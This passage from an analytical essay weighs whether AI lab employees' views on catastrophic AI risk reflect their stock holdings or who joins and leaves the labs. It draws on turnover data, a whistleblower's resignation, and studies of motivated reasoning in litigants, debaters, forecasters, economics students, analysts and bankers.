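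We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much departures could matter. In the invented example below, 40 of 100 recruits put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the other 60 put it at 10%, for an average of 22%. Nobody changes their estimate, and the table shows the average among those still employed two years later.

| Who leaves | 80 of 100 remain, as at Anthropic | 67 of 100 remain, as at OpenAI |
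|---|---|---|
| Worried and calm recruits at the same rate | 22% | 22% |
| Worried recruits at twice the rate of calm ones | 20.7% | 19.5% |
| Only worried recruits | 17.5% | 13.1% |

In the bottom row, OpenAI's remaining staff appear far calmer than the group it hired, even though nobody has changed their mind since joining. That case is extreme, because people also leave for better offers, to start companies or to move closer to family. If worried staff leave at twice the rate of calm staff, the average drops by only one to three points in two years. A drop of that size could explain a small difference between lab staff and outsiders, but a large difference would require nearly all the leavers to be worried.

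At Anthropic, hiring has probably mattered more than departures. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left in 2025, according to the data company Zeki. The ratio was 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to about 2 to 1 by summer 2026. These ratios partly reflect how fast each company is growing, so a low ratio does not prove that staff are unhappy.

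Many people who leave one lab join another. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and that the ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. If the more worried engineers were the ones who moved, the labs would grow further apart in their views, but the overall mix of views among lab staff would stay the same. However, SignalFire did not record what the engineers believed, and some of them may have moved because they wanted stock in the faster-growing company.

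The clearest example of such a move came in May 2024, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned as leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year and never provided the resources it had promised. Leike, a prominent critic of OpenAI's priorities, joined Anthropic the same month, which changed the mix of opinions at both companies even though his own stayed the same.

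### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said on X that the labs were not developing AI responsibly. Huamani (2026) reports that he had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests. He told Axios that he gave up his whole grant (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns OpenAI stock, but his post criticised OpenAI too, so he wasn't promoting that investment.

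Coxon wrote, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Selection would produce this difference if worried people preferred Anthropic. The difference also fits the higher rate at which Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Coxon was comparing more than two years at one company with four months at the other, and he may have known only a few teams at either.

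Coxon's account also contains hints of motivated reasoning. He told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He did not say that stock caused this fear, which could equally have come from colleagues or from an accurate view of the competition. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what competitive pressure would lead to.

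Coxon's departure removed one very worried person from Anthropic's staff, but Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly supported much of what he said about the danger, stayed. The three seem to disagree less about how dangerous AI is than about whether working at Anthropic helps. Two researchers who both put the risk at 30% could reasonably make opposite choices if one thinks the company reduces the risk and the other thinks it adds to it.

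If that pattern is common, departures would leave Anthropic's staff about as afraid of AI as before but more confident in their employer. That would make the incentive effect harder to detect, because confidence in one's own company is also the belief that equity most clearly encourages.

Staff who remain may also sound calmer than they are. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, people who rely on public interviews would underestimate how worried lab staff are.

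### What employees say about their own motives

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, has described the pull that money and prestige had on him. Ho, another former OpenAI researcher, was trying not to think about his vested but locked-up stock when Fortune (2026) interviewed him about his new company. Although he owned the stock, he was not enthusiastic about the labs' finances. He said chip makers were benefiting most from the race, while the labs captured only a fraction of the value their models create.

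Such testimony is most useful for explaining choices. An engineer usually knows whether she compared salaries before accepting a job, stayed an extra six months for her next batch of stock, or kept quiet in a meeting for fear of losing that stock. If many employees said they had joined for the money, that would be good evidence about who labs attract. It would not show that the money had changed anyone's beliefs, since a person can take a job for the pay without changing their mind about anything.

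People find it harder to notice changes in their own beliefs. In a 2023 career guide, 80,000 Hours relayed experts' warning that people should always assume their workplace affects them psychologically. The guide's example was that someone could come to care much less about AI safety purely because their colleagues do, without ever hearing an argument they would have accepted beforehand. 80,000 Hours thought this was becoming less of a problem as labs grew more concerned about the risks. Owning stock could also change a person's beliefs without their noticing.

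The guide recommends keeping in touch with people outside the lab and saving enough to live on for six to twelve months, so that leaving remains possible. It also advises people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure not to work at a lab. If readers followed that advice, those who joined would be harder to influence than average, and equity would have less effect on them than on a random group of engineers. But people who are easily influenced may not know it, and so may join anyway.

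An employee can only guess what she would believe today without the stock, and the stock may have affected the judgement she uses to guess. Her memory of her earlier views is also unreliable, because people often remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. A dated forecast from before she applied would be better evidence than even a sincere recollection.

Former employees may find it easier to admit that they once fooled themselves, but they also want to justify leaving, and saying that they saw through the company's reasoning makes that decision look wise. Current employees will rarely report that their shares have made them too confident, even if this is common, because those who realise it will normally lower their confidence and the rest have nothing to report.

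## Experiments and windfalls that gave people a stake

Researchers can test whether a stake changes people's beliefs by giving them one at random. Self-selection then cannot explain a difference in beliefs between those who gain from one answer and those who don't. Most of these experiments found that people lean towards the answer that benefits them, although the lean is often small and some studies found none.

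### Litigants and debaters

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published an experiment in which 94 people negotiated in pairs, as plaintiff and defendant, over a lawsuit about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both members of each pair read the same case file, said what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge would award. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the others learned them afterwards.

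*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reviews similar experiments and reports the size of the effect. When people knew their side before reading, partners' ideas of a fair settlement were about $26,000 further apart, and their predictions of the judge's award were about $25,500 further apart. Each effect was roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found smaller effects of about 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations.

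All the litigants knew their side when they negotiated, but only some knew it while reading the case file. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If the same is true at AI labs, equity should mostly affect how employees interpret evidence they see after the grant, such as internal test results. Someone who studied the arguments about AI risk before joining would be more like the litigants who read the file before learning their side, and might keep a more balanced view of those arguments.

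The litigants both argued for their side and stood to profit from it, and either could have biased them. Schwardmann and colleagues studied arguing on its own. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. In one debate, teams argued over whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the chance that some relevant facts were true and the chance that the side in favor would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. The researchers rewarded accurate answers, and nobody stood to earn money if the facts favored a particular side.

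Debaters still came to believe what helped their case. Those arguing for the motion rated facts that supported it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Before the debate, the side they argued had no clear effect on how debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

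Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly reduce the bias. The gap in beliefs about facts narrowed from 7.2 to 5.1 points and the gap in confidence widened from 6.9 to 7.9, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers measured confidence again only at the two online competitions. During the same debates, the difference between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters' beliefs about facts fell from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debating reinforced people's belief in their assigned side but not their political views, since many were arguing against those views.

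A lab employee who explains the company's approach to recruits, customers and worried relatives keeps rehearsing one side of an argument, whether or not she owns stock. Some of what looks like an effect of equity could therefore come from representing the company.

Debaters with more years of experience had a smaller gap in beliefs about facts, 4.1 points compared with 10.0 among the rest, but they were just as biased about the strength of their side's case. Asking lab staff whether their own company makes AI safer is closer to the question about the strength of a case, so expertise may not protect them much from bias in answering it.

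### Forecasters with money at stake

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) tested how a financial stake affects predictions when people don't have to argue for a side. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices, which could range from £4,000 to £16,000, and asked them to predict the price on a later date. He randomly made some groups "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and others "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. In most sessions, a student could earn up to £12 from the price itself. Students could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction.

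Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on average. This excludes 13 students who admitted to sometimes deliberately reporting something other than their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390. A student's role explained less than 2% of the variation in predictions for a given chart, so it was a poor guide to any one student's prediction. The gap was just over a quarter of a standard deviation, almost the same as for the debaters.

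However, other studies have given the result little support. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues report in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024) that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate it in 2022 and instead found that people leaned towards pessimism. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Coutts that found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and a 2021 study by Barron that found no sign that people learned more readily from good news than from bad news about their chances of winning money.

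### Fear of a loss

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had given mixed results because nearly all offered people something to gain. They ran five experiments with 1,714 participants, and in most of them they threatened people with something unpleasant.

In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam briefly saw a striped pattern and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a right tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, and in others a left tilt did. Their answers didn't affect whether the shock came, so the best strategy was to report what they saw. Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns but only 68.6% of the threatening ones.

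The next three experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and found gaps of about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Across all four, people were right about 78% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 70% when it was threatening, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains directly. One group of 300 people started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but the group that could lose money showed a wishful bias of about 14 points, while the group that could gain it showed a pessimistic bias of about 5 points.

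The pessimism may have been a form of insurance, because someone who predicts no gain may still earn an accuracy bonus if there is none. The effect nearly disappeared among people who described themselves as willing to take risks, which fits that explanation.

Fear therefore seems to increase wishful thinking. People facing losses reported more anxiety than those facing gains, and more anxious participants tended to be more biased, although the link between anxiety and bias was weak.

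These results suggest that equity's effect on beliefs may depend on whether employees see it as a possible gain or a possible loss. A new recruit who hopes her options will be valuable someday is like the people facing gains, who showed no wishful thinking. An employee who already counts the stock as savings has something to lose. If the experiments are a good guide, equity would distort beliefs more after a tender offer or stock market listing makes its value feel real, even if the number of shares stays the same.

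### Whether paying for accuracy helps

If people deceive themselves only when it is cheap, then a larger reward for being right should make them more realistic. In one well-known economic model that Mayraz tested, the bias is proportional to

κσ² / α

Here κ is how much a person gains when the price rises, σ² is how uncertain the price is, and α is the size of the reward for accuracy. A reward five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. In Mayraz's own rival model, wishful thinking is a flaw in how people form beliefs, and the bias is proportional to κσ² whatever the reward.

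| Experiment | Smaller reward | Bias | Larger reward | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayraz: price forecasts | £1 | £298 | £5 | £645 |
| Engelmann and colleagues: tilted patterns, monetary loss | £0.10 | 16.6 points | £8 | 17.0 points |
| Schwardmann and colleagues: facts | €5 | 7.5 points | €50 | 8.1 points |
| Schwardmann and colleagues: confidence in one's side | €5 | 9.0 points | €50 | 5.0 points |

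None of the differences between the smaller and larger rewards was statistically significant. Mayraz could reject the first model's prediction that the bias would shrink in proportion to the reward. The debaters' confidence became more realistic with the larger reward, but that change could easily be due to chance.

The participants did care about the money. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people offered more for accuracy took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. Their extra effort made no difference when the pattern had already vanished from the screen.

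Effort seemed to help more when people could use it to gather evidence. In another of these experiments, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. Those who sometimes counted became less biased when the reward was higher. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Only 36 people always counted, and because they chose to, they may have been unusually careful to begin with. But difficulty varied at random, and in all of the first four experiments people were more biased about patterns that were harder to identify, which supports the same conclusion. Mayraz likewise found a gap of £635 for the charts his students found most uncertain and £269 for the others.

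This suggests that better evidence would do more than rewards for accuracy to correct motivated beliefs among lab staff. The prizes in the LEAP forecasting panel encourage people to report what they believe, but they may do little to make those beliefs less biased. An engineer can test whether a model can write a certain program, but no test settles whether a much more capable future model will cause a catastrophe, so estimates of that risk leave far more room for wishful thinking.

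### Assets and political views

In three studies, people received land or investments that they could keep or trade for weeks or years, and researchers measured their beliefs about society rather than their forecasts. These assets resemble equity more than the stakes in a one-hour experiment do.

*The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) studied squatters on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. The government tried to buy the land for them, but only some of its legal owners accepted the compensation, while others fought it in court. Which squatters received titles therefore depended on the landowners' decisions, not on the squatters' own views. Those who received titles were later more likely to express beliefs favorable to free markets, such as the belief that money is important for happiness.

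Jha and Shayo ran an experiment with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the 2015 election, randomly giving some of them financial assets to trade. The assets shifted votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. Owners may have favored peace because conflict threatened their investments, but holding assets may also have made them pay more attention to how conflict harms the economy.

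*How financial markets shape social values and political views*, by Margalit and Shayo, describes a larger experiment with 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in the stock market. Participants received substantial sums to invest over six weeks, according to *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021). In an early draft, Margalit and Shayo (2017) report that investing moved people to the right on fairness, redistribution and whether success comes from merit or luck. Investors also became more supportive of privatising national insurance. Choosing investments for six weeks teaches people about markets as well as giving them a financial stake, so self-interest may not fully explain the shift.

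A Finnish windfall helps separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of wealth. In the 1990s, 17 local telephone companies belonged to their customers, who had to buy a certificate of participation to get a landline. Three became publicly listed firms and exchanged the certificates for shares. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) estimates that about 120,000 people came to own listed shares for the first time. The exchange made them no richer on paper, because they had swapped one claim on the same company for another.

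The researchers compared votes in about 2,300 postcode areas before and after the conversions. They estimated that a 10% rise in the share ownership rate led to a 1.3% to 3.1% rise in the vote for right-of-centre parties. The later, published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* puts the overall effect of the conversions at 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

Companies did not convert at random, and towns whose companies converted might already have been moving to the right. Kaustia and colleagues therefore also compared them with towns that had similar earlier voting trends, and the result held. But the data cover areas rather than individuals, so they cannot show that the new shareholders themselves changed their votes.

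Financial self-interest explains little of the change. Cutting the relevant tax by one percentage point would have given a typical new shareholder only about 60 cents extra a year. Kaustia and colleagues think owning shares led people to follow business news and look at politics as investors do.

Equity could affect lab staff in the same way. An engineer with Anthropic stock has a reason to read about the company's revenue, its rivals and new regulations, and she may end up expecting faster progress because she knows more. This would be an incentive effect, since the equity caused the change, but it wouldn't require her to deceive herself. A study that found such an effect would still have to check whether it made employees' forecasts more or less accurate.

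### From small stakes to lab equity

Mayraz's students could earn about £12 from a favorable price, while Anthropic's employees held stock and options worth an average of $44 million when the company listed. There is little evidence on how the bias changes with the size of the stake. When Mayraz halved the stake, the gap between farmers and bakers fell from £495 to £260, but those sessions had only 26 students, and he could not rule out chance. When Engelmann and colleagues made the possible loss 50 times as large, people reported more anxiety, but their bias rose by only about 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

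Those two results lead to different predictions. If bias grew in proportion to the stake, people with millions of dollars in stock would hold absurd beliefs, and they plainly don't. If having a stake matters but its size does not, an early employee with $100 million would be no more biased than a recent hire with $1 million. A comparison of employees with large and small grants would then show no difference in their beliefs, even if equity had affected them all.

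Suppose lab equity has about the same effect as being assigned a side in a debate. In the LEAP panel, one standard deviation in the estimated probability of rapid AI progress was about 15 percentage points, so the debaters' gap of a quarter of a standard deviation would be about 4 points. That gap was between two groups pulled in opposite directions, so an employee might differ from somebody with no stake by only half as much, or 2 points. The panel's comparison of lab staff with outside experts could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. An incentive effect of this size could exist at every lab without showing up in existing surveys.

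Lab equity also lasts for years. Among the online debaters, the effect on beliefs about facts was still about 80% as large the next day, and the results from Argentina and Finland suggest that ownership can change people's outlook for much longer. But repeated exposure does not always strengthen a bias. In the electric shock experiment, the bias was less than half as large in the second half of the session as in the first, perhaps because people got used to the shocks, although this drop too could be due to chance. The bias grew in one of the experiments with monetary losses.

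Random assignment also removes self-selection, which matters at a real company because employees chose to work there. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the shock experiment may have found a relatively small bias because its recruitment message mentioned shocks, so people who dreaded them stayed away. Labs may similarly attract people who are not very upset by the thought of an AI catastrophe, so they would have less need for wishful thinking to relieve their fear. Engelmann and colleagues also found that some people were consistently more prone to wishful thinking than others. An average from a random sample could therefore overstate or understate the effect on lab staff.

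The experiments on feared outcomes are the most relevant to estimates of catastrophe, but they give no reason to expect lab staff to be calmer than outsiders, because both groups have the same catastrophe to fear. If fear lowered everyone's estimate by 5 points, the gap between lab staff and outsiders would stay the same.

Unlike an outsider, an engineer who concludes that her lab is making a catastrophe more likely may feel that she has to resign and give up her unvested stock. No participant in these experiments stood to lose a job by reaching a particular conclusion. The litigants come closest, because admitting that the other side had a good case would have weakened their own position in the negotiation. They also showed some of the largest biases, even in the replication.

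## Studies of other occupations that separated selection from the job's influence

Experimenters can give people a stake at random, but nobody assigns careers that way, so researchers who study why economists or bankers think as they do must rely on people who chose those jobs. Several have found ways to separate the job's effects on people from differences that existed before they took it.

### Whether studying economics makes people selfish

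Economics students behave more selfishly than other students in many experiments. They may learn to do so from economic models, which usually assume people pursue their own interests, or selfish people may be more likely to study economics.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Adjusting for sex, year of study and the rules of the game reduced the gap to about 17 percentage points. The gap nearly disappeared when players could promise each other beforehand that they would cooperate.

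To look for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared newer students with more advanced ones in the games without promises.

| Share of choices to defect | First two years | Last two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% | −3.7 points |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% | −13.5 points |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points | +9.8 points |

This subtraction, called difference-in-differences, uses the change among other students to estimate how the economics majors would have changed if they had studied something else. On these figures, training would account for about 10 points of the 30-point gap among advanced students. But the advanced students were different people from the newer ones, and some of the newer majors had presumably taken economics classes already.

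In a second test, Cornell students in two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class said in September and again in December how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100, or to tell a supplier that it had forgotten to bill them for a computer. Shifts towards less honest answers were most common in the class of an economist who emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, less common in the other economics class, taught by a specialist on Maoist China, and least common in astronomy. The two economics classes had given almost identical answers in September. However, the situations were imaginary, and Frank and colleagues considered their evidence about the cause of the difference "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that it existed.

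Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected to relying on what students say and how they play games. They left envelopes of cash in classrooms, and the return rates suggested that economics students were, if anything, less selfish than others. But they could not tell who had picked up each envelope. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) conceded in their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, that the field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous.

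*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) is a much larger study, covering 96,783 decisions by 28,586 University of Zurich students between 1998 and 2001. Each semester, the university asked every student whether they wanted to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. New students decided before their first lecture, so the university's teaching could not have influenced their first decision.

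| Share giving to at least one fund | Economics and business students | Other students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lectures | 68.0% | 72.8% | 4.7 points |
| Basic stage, about two years (includes first decision) | 67.2% | 71.1% | 3.9 points |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 13.9 points |
| Doctoral students | 61.3% | 60.6% | −0.7 points |

The gap was nearly three times as large among students in the main stage as among new students. But many students fail the exam between the basic and main stages, so the two groups contain different kinds of people, and studying economics may not explain the difference. Frey and Meier therefore compared each student's decisions only with that student's other decisions, a method called fixed effects, which prevents a person's lasting traits from affecting the result. By this measure, another semester of economics made no clear difference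 to giving.

They also found that the gap came almost entirely from business students. Zurich's students choose between economics and business only after the basic stage. During that stage, 61% of those who later chose business gave money, compared with 73% of those who later chose economics, so future business students were less generous before the two groups separated. Treating all lab employees as one group in a survey could be a similar mistake, since a lab's salespeople and safety researchers may have had little in common when they arrived.

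The choice of comparison group mattered too. When they reached the main stage, business students' giving fell by 7.5 points relative to arts students', but veterinary students' giving fell by 8.0 points, though there is little reason to think veterinary courses teach selfishness.

Frey and Meier's result does not rule out an effect of training. Their fixed-effects estimate uses only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. By a rough calculation from their figures, eight semesters of economics could have moved a student's chance of giving from 65% to anywhere between 49% and 71%, with a best estimate of 61%. Students who had taken economics at high school were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to give. They may have learned selfishness there or chosen those schools because they were already less generous, so even a measurement taken before the first university lecture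 may miss people's original views.

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, included a group that the Zurich study lacked, students who took some economics but didn't major in it. At the University of Washington, students registering for classes could give $3 to each of two campaign groups. According to Bauman's newspaper article about the study, *The Dismal Education* (2011), the data covered 8,743 students from 1999 to 2002. In a typical quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the other group, which lobbied for affordable tuition, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

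Economics classes significantly reduced later giving among students who majored in other subjects, but not among economics majors. Bauman suggests that the majors were already less generous, either because they had changed in high school or because they were "born guilty". If lab jobs also have less effect on the people who choose them, a study of lab staff could find that equity had no effect on their beliefs, even though the same equity would influence a regulator or a professor.

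Economics students may give less for reasons other than selfishness. In *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, a page on Bauman's Stand-Up Economist website, several readers argued that the students might disapprove of the two groups. Bauman thought this less plausible for the tuition group, but he accepted that training could sometimes reduce donations by making students better informed. If lab staff's beliefs change after they join, the new beliefs could likewise be more accurate.

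Generosity is also a preference, while the dispute about lab staff is over beliefs, which may be easier to change. In their 1996 reply, Frank and colleagues argued that economics training encourages students to see people as mainly self-interested, and so to expect others to defect. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde, in *Economics students*, likewise describe these students as self-selected in preferences but indoctrinated in beliefs. The lack of a clear training effect on donations in Zurich is therefore weak evidence that a job does not change people's forecasts.

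### Google's internal prediction markets

Surveys can show that insiders and outsiders disagree, but not which group is wrong. Google's internal prediction markets allowed employees' beliefs to be checked against what actually happened. In a simple market of this kind, a contract pays $1 if an event occurs, such as a product launching on time. If the contract trades at 70 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 70%. If contracts at that price pay out only 55% of the time, the traders are too optimistic.

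*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) examined two and a half years of trading in Google's internal prediction markets and found that employees were too optimistic overall. The bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising, and new hires tended to take the optimistic side.

Selection does not easily explain the link with the share price, since a company's workforce barely changes from one day to the next. Good news about the projects does not obviously explain it either, because such news would raise the projects' real chances of success along with the share price, so employees who became more hopeful would not be making a larger error. However, optimists may trade more on days when the share price rises, which would move the market even if no one's beliefs changed.

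A rising share price may also put people in a good mood. *Mood Swings at Work*, a later working paper by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, examines how stock price movements relate to employees' effort and decisions. To separate mood from financial interest, a researcher would need to know whether employees with more stock reacted more strongly.

The optimism of new hires is evidence against stock as the explanation, since they had had little time to accumulate it. They may have chosen Google because they admired it, or they may not yet have seen many projects run late. Google was also famous by then and may have attracted keener recruits than in its early years. Following the same recruits for several years would show whether their optimism fades with experience.

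Colleagues also seem to matter. Cowgill and colleagues found strong correlations between the trades of employees who sat within a few feet of each other. This could be because neighbours influenced one another, shared information, or sat together because they already had similar jobs and opinions. If a company moves people's desks for unrelated reasons, a researcher can check whether new neighbours begin to trade alike.

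*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examined prediction markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company. According to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), the markets had some biases but still forecast better than the alternatives. Lab employees could similarly be too optimistic about their own projects and still predict AI progress better than outsiders.

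An AI lab could run the same kind of market on launch dates, test scores and safety incidents, then compare errors across employees with different original stock grants. This research would need a company's cooperation, which is plausible. Cowgill worked at Google when he wrote the 2008 paper, and he and Zitzewitz later wrote another, on equity pay, using data on individual Google employees. Like LEAP's prizes, such markets could do little for estimates of extinction risk.

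### Analysts who drop the stocks they dislike

Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' profits and recommend which shares to buy. Their published opinions are too favorable on average. Financial incentives are an obvious possible explanation, since an analyst who writes a harsh report can lose access to the company's managers, and the brokerage can lose banking business.

*Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) showed that part of analysts' optimism comes from their choice of which companies to follow. The study included 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who covered 3,774 companies, according to Stanford University's *The Trouble with Good News*. Analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favorable. They also dropped unprofitable companies, according to the research summary in *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016).

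For example, an analyst might rate ten companies from 1 to 5, with two at each rating, for an average of 3. If she then stops covering the two she rated 1, the average of her published ratings rises to 3.5, although she has not changed her opinion of any company.

The method is to examine opinions just before they disappear and just after they first appear. For lab staff, researchers would record what people believed in their last months before resigning and compare them with colleagues who stayed. The same approach could apply to topics, since an employee who posts about her company's safety work when she is impressed but not when she is worried will sound more confident than she is, without posting anything false.

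This kind of selection does not rule out the influence of money, because an analyst may drop a company to avoid the consequences of publishing a low rating. The finding also does not show that her published ratings are unbiased, since she could drop the companies she likes least and still exaggerate the prospects of the rest.

*Uncovering Expected Returns* treats analysts' decisions about which companies to cover as clues to their expectations, because analysts have limited time and prefer to follow companies they expect to do well. People's decisions to apply to a lab, turn down an offer or resign could provide similar clues, although pay and family circumstances also affect those choices.

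### Bankers' own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. A common explanation of the crisis is that the bankers knew house prices were too high but kept selling because it paid well. If so, we would expect them to have been careful with their own money.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether managers who worked on mortgage securities saw the housing crash coming. They compared the personal home purchases and sales of about 400 mid-level managers with those of stock analysts and of lawyers who did not specialise in real estate, two groups with no special knowledge of housing. If the managers had seen the crash coming, more of them should have sold their homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided moving to bigger ones.

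On average, the managers neither timed the market nor showed unusual caution. Most apparently believed in the boom, or at least did not doubt it enough to act. The study therefore offers a way to distinguish people's actual beliefs from their stated ones without questioning them. Its findings are also consistent with the experiments in which larger rewards for accuracy failed to reduce bias, because a home is usually among a family's largest investments.

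In the preliminary version of the study, Cheng and colleagues (2012) also reported that real estate lawyers did better in their own home transactions than the managers. These lawyers understood property but did not work in securitisation, so they roughly correspond to people who know a lot about AI but own no lab stock. The comparison is imperfect because a housing boom brings real estate lawyers more work, which gives them their own reason to hope it continues.

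The managers' house purchases are evidence of what they believed about housing, but don't show how they came to believe it. People who were confident about housing may have sought jobs in securitisation, or years of selling the securities may have convinced them. To distinguish these explanations, Cheng and colleagues would have needed data on the managers' housing decisions before they entered the business. The purchases are also imperfect evidence of belief, because people buy homes when they have children or receive a large bonus, and a banker who expects a crash may still not want to move her family.

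AI lab staff also make financial choices that give evidence of their beliefs, such as how much to save for retirement, whether to take out a 30-year mortgage and how much stock to sell. These choices are harder to interpret than a house purchase in 2005. Someone who saves little may expect AI to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, and someone who sells stock may just want to spread their risks.

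### Paying options to people who are already optimistic

In all these cases, researchers asked how a job might affect people's beliefs. Research on stock options instead considers how people's beliefs help determine who owns equity.

Many companies give stock options to ordinary employees as well as executives, which is puzzling if the aim is to make people work harder. An employee who owns 0.01% of a company and adds $10,000 to its value gains $1. In an early draft, Oyer and Schaefer (2001) concluded that options give employees below the top executives a trivial incentive to work harder in any firm with about ten or more workers.

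Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested whether firms grant options to make employees work harder, to attract certain kinds of employees, or to keep employees from leaving. They calculated whether the size of real grants made sense under each explanation and examined which firms chose to make them. They rejected the first explanation and found that the other two fitted the data. Their result concerns effort, so it does not count against the idea that equity changes what employees believe.

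Options can attract optimists because optimists value them more highly. Suppose an engineer can choose between $205,000 in cash at one company and $150,000 plus options with a market value of $50,000 at another. An optimist who values the options at $70,000 sees the second offer as worth $220,000 and takes it. A doubter who values them at $30,000 sees it as worth $180,000 and takes the cash. At the options' market value, the second company hires the optimist for $5,000 less than its rival offered. Its staff would then own more equity and have more confidence in their employer than the rival's staff before anyone had decided whether to sell.

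Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee sentiment and stock option compensation*, point out a flaw in this reasoning. If the company's shares trade publicly, an optimist can take the cash job and buy the shares herself. The company can therefore profit from paying optimists in options only if they prefer its options to ordinary shares, or if the shares are overpriced. In a working paper version, Bergman and Jenter (2005) reported that firms grant options widely when their employees are likely to be too optimistic about the stock.

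That flaw matters less at a private AI lab. Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, most engineers who believed in the company could not easily buy its shares, and for many of them a job was the most practical way to own a large stake. This is still largely true of OpenAI. Bergman and Jenter's argument therefore implies that equity should attract optimists more strongly to private labs than to Google, and should attract them less strongly to Anthropic now that anyone can buy its stock. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay doesn't prevent this selection, because even a fixed package appeals most to people who expect the shares to rise.

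The evidence for this effect is indirect because both pairs of researchers inferred employees' beliefs from companies' decisions to grant options. A company whose shares have risen might also grant more options because rivals are trying to hire its staff. Researchers could test the effect directly by recording candidates' forecasts for the company before they saw an offer, then checking whether the more optimistic candidates were more likely to choose equity over cash.

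### How often selection explained the difference

| Group | Did selection contribute? | Did the job or training change people? |
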